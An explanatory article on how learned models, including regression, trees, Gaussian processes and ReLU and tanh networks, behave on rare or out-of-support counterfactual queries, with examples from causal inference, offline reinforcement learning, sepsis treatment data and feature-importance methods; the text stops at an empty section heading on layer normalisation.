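# How learned models extrapolate to rare counterfactual cases, and what this means for decisions based on them

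## What is a model being asked when it is asked "what if"?

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Given a patient's record, it might return a risk of death; given a robot's position and a motor command, it might return the robot's position a moment later. People use these models both to describe what usually happens and to choose between actions. Choosing requires comparing the likely results of several actions, including some that rarely or never appear in the examples, and the model returns an output for those just as it does for common ones. Statisticians, deep learning theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time) have all studied how much to trust such outputs. They share some terms but sometimes use them to mean different things.

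### Fitting by average loss

Such a model is called a function approximator. It has adjustable parameters, as a neural network does, and once someone has fitted it to examples, it can return an output for any input. A simpler alternative is a table with one entry per case. Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that tables work when there are few cases, and that neural networks replace them when the inputs are images or streams of sensor readings. If a case never came up, its table entry keeps whatever starting value the programmer gave it, and anyone who keeps a count of visits can see that it is untouched. A network instead computes every output by the same arithmetic, whether or not the input resembles anything in the examples.

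To train the model, the programmer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is the squared difference between the output f(x) and the correct answer y. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the n examples, (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², as small as possible. Each example has weight 1/n, so each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training examples.

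A low average loss can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose the typical squared error is 1, and one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind on which the model is off by 10. The squared error there is 100, but it adds only 0.01 to the average. The average loss rises from 1 to about 1.01, an increase that few people would notice and that training would gain little by removing. If the training examples include none of the rare kind, the model can return anything there without affecting the loss. Testing on new examples from the same source does not expose the problem. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that minimising average loss gives no guarantee about errors on inputs unlike those in training. The output on such inputs may still be right, since the parameters that fit the common cases also determine the rare ones, but a low average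 loss is not evidence that it is.

### Where the data end

The support of the training data is the set of inputs that the process generating the data can produce. Whether an input is in the support depends on its joint setting, which is the combination of all its values. A joint setting can be rare or impossible even when each of its values is common. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so it may contain many camels and many meadows but no camel in a meadow.

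A rare combination of inputs and an impossible one pose different problems. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) distinguishes a "reweighted" shift, in which new inputs share the support of the training data and only their frequencies change, from a shift to inputs outside the support. More data from the same process would eventually include enough of the rare cases under a reweighted shift, but no amount would include cases outside the support. The two can be hard to tell apart in a finite dataset, because a combination that occurs once in a million cases will probably be missing from a dataset of 100,000, just as an impossible one would be.

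Researchers disagree about where interpolation (prediction among the data) stops and extrapolation (prediction beyond them) begins. Xu and colleagues draw the line at the support of the training distribution, and measure how well a model extrapolates by its average loss on inputs outside that support. Others draw it at the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the hull, and reports finding no existing definition of either term in the machine learning literature.

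The two boundaries can differ widely. If the data form a ring, the centre of the ring lies inside the hull but outside the support. The opposite case, a point inside the support but outside the hull, is much more common when there are many inputs, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. When d is large and points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point from the same ball will almost surely fall outside the hull unless the dataset holds more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A trained image network represented each picture by 512 numbers, of which they kept a random few. About 90 percent of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures when they kept 10 numbers,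 but only about 1 percent did when they kept 30.

Image classifiers still do well on test pictures, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance. That seems right for new inputs from the same source. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) similarly notes that an input outside the hull need not come from a different distribution. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), a model may predict better just outside the hull but close to known data than inside it where data are sparse, though points outside are generally harder in practice. The support is more useful than the hull for judging whether the data bear on a question, and "extrapolation" without further qualification means prediction outside the support. The hull's one practical advantage is that it can be computed from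 the dataset, whereas the support has to be inferred from knowledge of how the data arose.

### Observing an action and setting it

Some of a model's inputs describe the state of the world, and others describe actions by a person or machine. When the inputs include an action, "what outcome goes with this input?" can mean several things. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three kinds of question, under the headings seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Imagining covers cases that are already over, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

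A model can accurately predict what happens under usual care and still be wrong about what would happen if that care changed. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a model that researchers trained in 1997 on hospitalised pneumonia patients. The researchers wanted to know how likely a patient was to survive if sent home, but their records only showed survival with the usual inpatient care. They stated their assumption that the two would be similar for patients at low risk of dying in hospital. A 2015 evaluation found that this assumption fails for patients with asthma. These patients survived more often than other pneumonia patients because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care, and they would be much less likely to survive if sent home. The link between asthma and survival was real, but it included the effect of the doctors' response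 to the asthma, which a patient sent home would not receive.

Causal notation keeps the two questions apart. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where someone observed x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call X and Y confounded when the two probabilities differ. If the records include Z, the direct causes of the action, an adjustment formula recovers the effect of setting X:

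P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The formula estimates the outcome for each value of Z among the cases that received the action, then averages these estimates, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole population. It requires an outcome for every combination of action and circumstance, including combinations that no one ever chose and that therefore lie outside the support of the data. In the pneumonia study, it would require survival among asthmatic patients sent home, but the data include only inpatients. A function approximator with "sent home" as an input would still produce a number for these patients.

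Asking about a past case is harder still, because what happened is evidence about the circumstances. Hardt and Recht work through an example with two roads. On half of all mornings, traffic is bad everywhere. On the other half, a road is clear unless it has an accident, which happens on each road independently with probability 1/2. A driver picks a road by coin toss. On a new morning, setting the choice to road 0 gives a clear run with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now suppose the driver took road 1 this morning and got stuck. There are four equally likely combinations of general traffic and accident on road 1, and the jam rules out good traffic with no accident. Only one of the other three has good traffic, and road 0 would still have had a 1/2 chance of an accident, so the probability that it would have been clear is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

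Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps: revise beliefs about the hidden circumstances in light of what happened, change the action, and work out the result. This requires knowing how those circumstances produce outcomes. Hardt and Recht note that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but different results for a past case, so even perfect experiments may not establish what would have happened in that case. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states more generally that moving from association to intervention, or from intervention to counterfactual, requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

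Causal theorists often reserve the word "counterfactual" for questions about past cases. Levine and colleagues use it more loosely for any "what if" question about a course of action different from the one in the data. In this broader sense, a counterfactual query is a question to a model about what would happen under an action or condition other than the one that occurred. Someone deciding what to do next mostly needs to know what would happen if an action were set from outside.

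### Policies and the value of an action

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for such decisions. A state s describes the situation, and a policy is a rule that picks an action a in each state. The behaviour policy is the policy, human or machine, whose choices produced the data. For treatment histories, it is how the physicians chose treatments. Each action yields a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

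Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the action value Q(s,a) as the expected total of discounted rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

His example is a column of three squares with an exit at each end. The player can move only up or down, and the only reward is 1 for leaving by the bottom exit. After the first move, the player follows the best available policy. With γ = 0, only the next step's reward counts, so the only action with any value is moving down from the lowest square. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward's value, so moving up and moving down from the middle square are both worth 1, since a player who moves up can turn round and still reach the bottom exit. With γ = 0.9, moving down from the middle is worth 0.9, while moving up is worth about 0.73 because of the detour.

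The greedy rule then takes the action with the highest estimate, which here is "down". When the values are exact and are calculated for the best possible play afterwards, the greedy rule is the best policy. In practice the values are estimates, usually from a function approximator, and the rule uses them as if they were exact.

Q(s,a) is the expected result of taking action a in state s, regardless of what the behaviour policy would have done. If the physicians in the treatment file acted on something the file does not record, such as how ill a patient looked, then the average result after treatment a reflects both the treatment's effect and the physicians' reasons for giving it. Even with complete records, the data contain results only for the actions the behaviour policy took. Improving on that policy requires estimating the results of other actions. This is why Levine and colleagues put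 counterfactual queries at the core of offline reinforcement learning, the attempt to learn a policy from a fixed dataset without being able to try new actions.

A new policy also changes which states come up. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner that copies correct actions over a task of H steps and makes mistakes at a rate ε on states like those in its training data. After one mistake, it may reach unfamiliar states where that rate no longer holds, and keep making mistakes. The best available bound on its expected number of mistakes therefore grows with H²ε. If the training states come from the learner's own policy, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

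### What makes a counterfactual extreme

An extreme counterfactual is a query about a combination of action and state that is far from all the training data. The action and the state may each be common, as long as they hardly ever occur together. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, warn that conclusions drawn this far from the data can rest largely on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions", even when the model fits its data well. Functions that agree perfectly on the support of that data can still differ outside it, and *Engression* (2023) treats this difference as a separate form of uncertainty.

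When a model makes a prediction for a case with few or no close precedents in its training data, it returns a number in the same units and with the same number of decimal places as it would for a case with thousands, so the output doesn't show which kind of case it is. Some models also return a probability or a margin of error, but if that figure comes from the same kind of fitting, it is an extrapolation too. Suppose a model estimates one treatment at 0.90 for a patient, based on 5,000 similar patients who received it, and another at 0.93, though no similar patient has received it. The greedy rule picks the second treatment because its estimate is higher.

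## Why can a model trained on realistic data be asked about cases that almost never occur?

A model accepts any combination of input values, but only a small fraction of those combinations occur in the real world because the inputs are correlated. For example, tall people tend to weigh more, and doctors give sicker patients stronger treatment.

### How far a combination lies from the data

Suppose a hospital records how severe each patient's illness is and what dose of a drug they receive. A statistician standardises both numbers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. An average patient then has severity 0, and a patient at severity 2 is two standard deviations sicker than average. If severity follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, about one patient in 44 is at least that ill. The doctors match dose closely to severity, so the two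 have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that either number determines the other exactly.

Now take a very ill patient on a high dose, at (2, 2), and an equally ill patient on a low dose, at (2, −2). A severity of 2, a dose of 2 and a dose of −2 are all moderately unusual values that any large hospital would see regularly. On graph paper, both points lie 2.8 units from the centre. A ruler ignores the correlation, however. The Mahalanobis distance takes it into account by measuring how far a point lies from the centre relative to the spread of the data in that direction. For standardised severity s and dose a with correlation ρ, its square is

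d² = (s² − 2ρsa + a²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.95, the denominator is 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975, and the two cases come out as follows:

(2, 2): d² = (4 − 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 ≈ 4.1, so d ≈ 2.0

(2, −2): d² = (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 160, so d ≈ 12.6

The difference between severity and dose explains the second number. Doctors match dose to severity, so this difference is usually small, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32. For the patient at (2, −2), the difference is 4, which is 12.6 standard deviations.

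If the two variables are jointly normal, the share of patients farther out than d is exp(−d²/2). That gives about 13 percent for the first case and about 2 in 10³⁵ for the second. The second figure is too small to take literally, because a typing error or a patient who refuses treatment would produce such a record far more often. Still, a hospital could collect data for decades and have almost nothing near (2, −2). The point is technically inside the support, because a normal distribution gives every region some probability.

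### Why the gap widens with more inputs

Ten measurements, each divided into ten levels, make 10 billion combinations. A million patients could cover at most one in 10,000 of them, and would cover far fewer in practice because many patients have similar measurements. A combination of values can also be very unusual even when no single value is. Suppose ten standardised inputs all have pairwise correlations of 0.95, and we measure how far a patient is from the centre using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for those correlations. A patient with every value at 2 is only about 2.0 from the centre, but one with five values at 2 and five at −2 is 28.3 away.

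Analysts nevertheless have good reason to add inputs, because the adjustment formula works only if the records include the causes of the treatment, and a longer list of patient characteristics makes that more plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that a longer list also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment. Overlap means that every action has some chance of being taken in every kind of situation in the data. With one treatment, where T = 1 for treated patients and T = 0 for the others, overlap requires the probability e(X) = P(T = 1 | X) to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every set of characteristics X. Many estimation methods need a stricter version, in which e(X) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero.

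Strict overlap limits how much treated and untreated patients can differ. Let p be the number of inputs, and let μ₁ₖ and μ₀ₖ be the averages of input k among treated and untreated patients. D'Amour and colleagues prove that

(1/p) Σₖ |μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ| ≤ √(V · B / p)

Here V is the largest variance within one of the two groups along any direction in the input space. B depends only on η and the share of patients treated. If half the patients are treated, B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4, or about 7.1 for η = 0.1. For independent inputs with variance 1, V is 1, so the average gap can be at most 2.7 standard deviations with one input, 0.27 with a hundred and 0.027 with ten thousand. So with thousands of independent inputs, the two groups must be almost identical on the average input, which would be surprising in a hospital that gives the treatment to its sicker patients.

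The theorem allows overlap to hold in some large datasets. When the inputs are strongly correlated, V can grow in proportion to p, and the bound then doesn't change. For example, a hundred strongly correlated measurements of severity give little more information about the patient than one. Overlap can also hold if doctors base the treatment on only a few of the recorded inputs. An analyst who relies on strict overlap assumes that something like this is true. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls strict overlap a strong requirement in observational studies with many covariates (the recorded characteristics).

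Analysts can check for strict overlap by training a classifier to predict who received the treatment. Under strict overlap, no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − η, so 97 percent accuracy rules out η = 0.1. Analysts often respond by trimming, or dropping the patients whose treatment status was nearly certain. By another of D'Amour and colleagues' bounds, trimming to η = 0.1 in this case would keep at most 0.03/0.1, or 30 percent, of the patients. The resulting estimate generally describes only the patients who remain.

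### Actions that the behaviour policy leaves out

The probabilities of k actions add up to 1, so at least one action has a probability of 1/k or less, and this limit falls as k grows. *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* (2026) concludes that near-violations of overlap are unavoidable when the number of separate treatments grows without limit. Data on some actions is even scarcer when the behaviour policy is nearly deterministic, meaning that it almost always takes the same action in a given state. If it only ever takes one action in that state, the records contain no information about the rewards of the others, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) observes.

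Companies that recommend films or music face this problem because their systems may choose from only a small percentage of a large catalogue for a given user. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call the actions a system never takes "blind spots" and show that collecting more data from the same policy does not remove them. They study a common method that estimates a new policy's value by reweighting recorded rewards, which in effect gives unseen actions a reward of zero. If rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible score, so even with unlimited data the method can rank a bad policy that relies on unseen actions above a better one.

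Hospital records for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, can contain very few examples of a given treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses records of 19,275 intensive care patients. It divides intravenous fluids into five levels and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, into another five, giving 25 possible actions every four hours. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) uses the same 25 actions and groups patients' conditions into 750 states. One state, in which most readings were close to normal, occurred 632 times in the training data. Clinicians' most common choice there, which they made 161 times, was 30 cc of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 cc and a vasopressor, an action clinicians had chosen 6 times.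 In 15 states, the recommended action made up at most 1 percent of clinicians' actions.

Even actions that appear in the data may vary too little to reveal their effects. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models to predict changes in sepsis severity. In preliminary results, adding clinicians' actions as an input did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that clinicians may treat similar patients too consistently for the data to show what the treatment does.

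Any particular sequence of actions is rarer still. Histories in Gottesman and colleagues' data contain up to 20 decisions, and with 25 possible actions at each step, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences of that length. If a new policy agreed with the doctors 80 percent of the time, independently at each step, only about 5 percent (0.8¹³) of histories with 13 steps, the average length, would follow it throughout.

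### Procedures that generate unlikely queries

Several standard procedures routinely generate cases like (2, −2), which would hardly ever come up if every query described the next patient and the dose the doctors chose.

The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimate, so it has to compute an estimate for every action. In the sepsis data, that means 25 estimates for each state, including one for withholding treatment from the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend withholding treatment from these patients. Most of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the treatments in the data looked poor. There were no data on such patients going untreated, so nothing could correct the estimate for withholding treatment.

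A planner searches more widely, using a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from a situation and an action, to try out long sequences of actions and keep those with the best predicted results. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), a standard planner tried 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per problem. On one navigation task, the share of plans that worked peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, although their predicted results kept improving. Keeping every action within the range seen in training did not help on a robot arm task, where only 3 percent of the planned actions were outside that range to begin with. With this limit, the final plan still failed on 16 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and its overall success rate fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. Those plans combined ordinary actions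 into sequences that the model mispredicted, much as (2, −2) combines two ordinary values.

Some planners use the model's gradient to adjust actions step by step towards a better predicted outcome. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that these planners, too, are not restricted to the kinds of behaviour seen in training. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that tries only variations on what an existing policy would do, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

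Estimating an average treatment effect requires predictions for unlikely cases. The effect is the average outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the average outcome if no one did, so the analyst must predict each patient's outcome under the option that the patient did not get. For the drug in the running example, comparing "everyone at dose 2" with "everyone at dose −2" includes the most severely ill patients on the low dose and the healthiest on the high one. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a model fitted only to adults, which can still return a prediction for a 16-year-old. The accuracy of that prediction depends on whether the formula that the analyst assumed still holds at that age. The paper suggests comparing the range of each variable in the two groups, but warns that this check is incomplete. The patient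 at (2, −2) would pass it on both severity and dose, even though that combination almost never occurs.

Asking about a smaller change only partly helps. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) simulates a policy that cuts one of two correlated treatments by 20 or 30 percent and leaves the other unchanged. In one version, the treatment being cut never falls below a fixed minimum in the data, so the policy moves some cases below that minimum, where there is no data. In the other versions, every combination of treatments is possible, but some of the combinations the policy creates are rare. They are rarer among cases where the two treatments have a correlation of 0.9 than among those where it is 0.2.

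Some researchers generate unlikely queries to give a learner more varied training data. In *Beyond the Known*, Nguyen, Le Pham Van and colleagues (2025) count an action as counterfactual only if the policy that produced the data was unlikely to choose it. They use a model to predict what would have followed and add the results to the training set. They filter out the most extreme actions, which may add too much noise. With this filter, performance improved on a range of games and simulated control tasks.

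### Explanations that change one input at a time

People also query models to find out how they work, and many of the usual methods change one input while leaving the others alone. A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one input varies. For input j at value x, the program computes

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(record i, with input j set to x)

A partial dependence plot computes its point for dose −2 by setting all N patients to that dose, including those at severity 2, and averaging the model's outputs. Permutation importance shuffles one column, such as dose, among the patients and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling dose removes its correlation with severity. In the running example, the gap between severity and dose exceeds three times its original standard deviation in about half of the shuffled records, compared with 0.3 percent of the real records.

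*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a more obvious example, in which shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender leads to as many queries about pregnant men as about pregnant women. To measure the harm, the paper simulates an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus noise, with the first five weighted equally. When all inputs were independent, random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a larger weight. The linear model still ranked the inputs correctly because its form matched the simulated relationship, which made its predictions accurate even where it had no data.

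Shapley values split a single prediction into a contribution from each input. To calculate them, a program keeps some inputs at their real values, fills in the rest, and averages how much each input changes the output over different choices of which to keep. In the common "marginal" version, the filled-in values come from other records, even if they don't fit the values that were kept. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two inputs, where the second indicates only whether the first is positive, and the method queries the model about negative numbers marked as positive.

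The effect on an explanation can be large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to Boston house prices, and it predicted held-out prices well. One house had a price of 8.8 in the dataset's units and a predicted price of 6.0, but one of the queries used to compute its Shapley values had a predicted price of −1000. On the same data, the overall effect on a neural network and a random forest was small, although shuffling still inflated the network's importance score for one input by about 300 percent. The regression did worst here, even though a linear model did best in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. This is probably because the regression's interaction terms multiply inputs together, and the products can become very large for combinations outside the data.

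These queries can be useful. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". If someone is testing how software would respond to a corrupted record, a query at (2, −2) shows exactly what the function returns there. Someone trying to learn how dose affects patients also needs the output to match reality. Realism can also make an explanation harder to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley value and found the clearest was a version that treats all the missing inputs as independent, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

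### Combinations inside the model

Unlikely combinations can also arise among the features that a model detects in its input. In *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) imagines a network that reports whether a cat is present, how many legs it has and whether it is grinning. In every real scene used for training, no cat means no legs and no grin. But training does not necessarily make the network follow this rule on every input, so some input might make it report a grin and no cat.

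Armstrong's other example is a picture of a pig, altered so that a classifier labels it an airliner. If the network also classified whether the object had fur or wings, he suggests, it might label the picture an airliner with fur and no wings. He expects such mistakes to become harder to produce as networks track more features, because an attacker would have to fake all of them. A reader of the post objected that an attacker could shift many internal features slightly, so that the network would also label the picture as having wings and no fur. Neither tested the idea. If Armstrong is right, though, checking only the inputs could miss some unlikely combinations, because the altered picture still looks like an ordinary pig.

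## What does a neural network output where it has no data?

In the hospital example, doctors almost never give a very ill patient a low dose, so a model's output for that case (severity 2, dose −2) depends more on the type of model than on the records. Some types continue a trend without limit, while others level off or return to an average.

### Regression, trees and Gaussian processes

Linear regression predicts a weighted sum of the inputs, with the same weights everywhere. If the fitted risk score is 10 + 3s − 2a for severity s and dose a, the prediction is 12 for a common patient at (s, a) = (2, 2) and 20 for an extremely rare one at (2, −2). Polynomial regression adds powers and products of the inputs, and the terms with the highest power dominate the prediction far from the data. A term of 0.01x³ contributes only 0.01 at x = 1, where it hardly affects the fit, but 10 at x = 10 and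 10,000 at x = 100.

A decision tree sorts cases into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether severity is above 1.5, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each group. These averages can't fall outside the range of recorded outcomes. The outermost groups extend indefinitely, so the prediction stays constant beyond the data. If nearly all the sickest patients got a high dose, the tree may group them by severity alone and predict the high-dose outcome even for the low-dose patient at (2, −2).

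A Gaussian process predicts from similarity. The analyst chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. Given exact training outputs y at inputs X, and a starting guess of zero everywhere, the prediction at a new input x* is

m(x*) = k(x*, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ y

One common kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), shrinks toward zero as x and x′ move apart. With a single training output of 10 at x = 0, the prediction is 6.1 at x = 1, 1.4 at x = 2 and 0.1 at x = 3. It soon returns to the starting guess, and the margin of error widens along the way. With the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ and a single training output of 10 at x = 1, the prediction is instead 10x, which keeps growing as x increases. The same prediction formula describes very wide neural networks, with a kernel determined by their architecture.

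### Units that saturate

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. The activation function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. In a network that uses tanh, as an input moves far out in one direction, the sums in the first layer grow in magnitude and its units settle near −1 or 1. Later layers then receive nearly constant numbers, so the output barely changes.

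*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that the output of a tanh network of any fixed depth and width approaches a constant as its input grows in any fixed direction, though the constant can differ between directions. For networks with a single input x, *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) shows that the output approaches its constant exponentially. Beyond the upper end b of the training interval, it differs from that constant by at most C·exp(−κ(x − b)). Both C and κ depend on the fitted parameters, so a particular network's output may still change a lot just past the edge of its data.

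The final constant can be far from any value in the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of sigmoid units, which have a similar S-shaped curve, on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Over the training range, the true function averages 3 and never exceeds 9.

### Straight lines in ReLU networks

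A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary between its "on" and "off" sides is where the sum equals zero. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit's boundary is a straight line. A later unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, because the later unit's inputs follow a different formula on each side.

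These boundaries cut the input space into pieces. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which three first-layer units cut the plane into 7 pieces, and a fourth unit, in the second layer, splits 6 of those in two, making 13. The same units are on throughout a piece, so the network reduces there to one linear formula, f(x) = Wx + b. Each piece has its own W and b. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but it is always finite.

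A point moving away from the data in a straight line therefore eventually crosses a last boundary, beyond which no unit switches on or off and the network's output follows a single linear formula. In a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, each unit can switch at most once along the line, so the point crosses at most 64 boundaries.

Training puts the bends where they reduce the error on the examples. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with networks of 12 ReLU units, using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced examples. With more examples, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mainly moved the bends to better places. Outside the range of the examples, a bend does not reduce the training error, so the last piece continues in a straight line. For a ReLU network trained on x² up to x = 3, Rocha and colleagues give this line as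 roughly 6x − 9. That is 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 1,191 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

Their analysis also covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, but their GELU network grew on both sides. Of its 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and grew to the right, while 30 had negative weights and grew to the left. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200. Fourteen of 15 such networks, with widths from 4 to 128, grew on both sides, and the exception had only positive input weights.

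The final slope can also depend on parameters that training never adjusted. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) fitted the line y = 2x + 1 with six ReLU units, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, a unit's starting threshold was 2.0, just above the largest training input. That unit was off for every training input, so it had no effect on the loss and training never changed it. It switched on for inputs above 2, where it added an arbitrary slope to the prediction. Errors on new inputs stayed higher than in a version where every threshold started within the range of the training inputs.

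A classifier can become falsely certain far from its training data if the gap between its class scores keeps growing linearly. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the gap between two classes' scores is 0.5t at distance t from the centre, the leading class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5t)), which is 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident far from the data. As a remedy, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose probability comes to dominate there. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*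 (2021) points out that confidence can't become arbitrarily high when inputs have a limited range, as pixel brightness does.

### Where the straight line begins

Counting pieces shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but the last boundary could lie a long way out. Xu and colleagues prove a sharper result by using a simplified kind of training called the neural tangent kernel regime. The network is infinitely wide, starts from random parameters at a particular scale, and takes infinitely small training steps. Training then has the same result as regression with a fixed kernel,

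Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where ∇f(x) lists how much each parameter affects the output at x. The kernel is large when adjusting the parameters to change the output at x′ also changes it at x. Averaged over random starting points, the trained network's output is the Gaussian process prediction with this kernel.

Their theorem covers a ReLU network with two layers (one hidden layer and an output layer), trained in this regime with squared loss. Take any direction v and move out to the point tv. A further step of length h changes the output by an amount that approaches a fixed multiple of h:

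[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

The slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The ratio is within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε, so halving the guaranteed error takes about twice the distance. In experiments with finite networks, Xu and colleagues found that predictions became almost linear just outside the training range, where fitted lines always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. This held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to deeper networks. It also shows that networks whose units multiply one another's outputs can extrapolate along polynomial curves up to a fixed degree.

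The network's slope can differ by direction, so its output isn't limited to a single flat surface. With suitable training settings, it can correctly extrapolate |x₁| + |x₂|, which is a straight line along every ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, which curve along those rays.

Even when the true function is linear, β·x, how well a network extrapolates depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues prove that the two-layer network converges to β·x everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution's support includes a connected region that meets every ray from the origin. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if they are placed at d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. In their experiments, errors outside the training data were much larger when one input never varied, or when some inputs took only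 positive or only negative values.

In the hospital example, the data technically meet this condition, since a normal distribution surrounds the origin in every direction. But along the line from the origin to (2, −2), their standard deviation is only 0.22. Few patients lie more than 0.7 units out in that direction, and the query lies 2.8 units out. The theorem assumes exact outcomes, a linear relationship and unlimited data. With noisy records, the network has to estimate a slope from a narrow range and extend it four times as far, which makes the error due to the slope four times as large. Separate training runs can produce different slopes in that direction.

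### Bounding the output with layer normalisation

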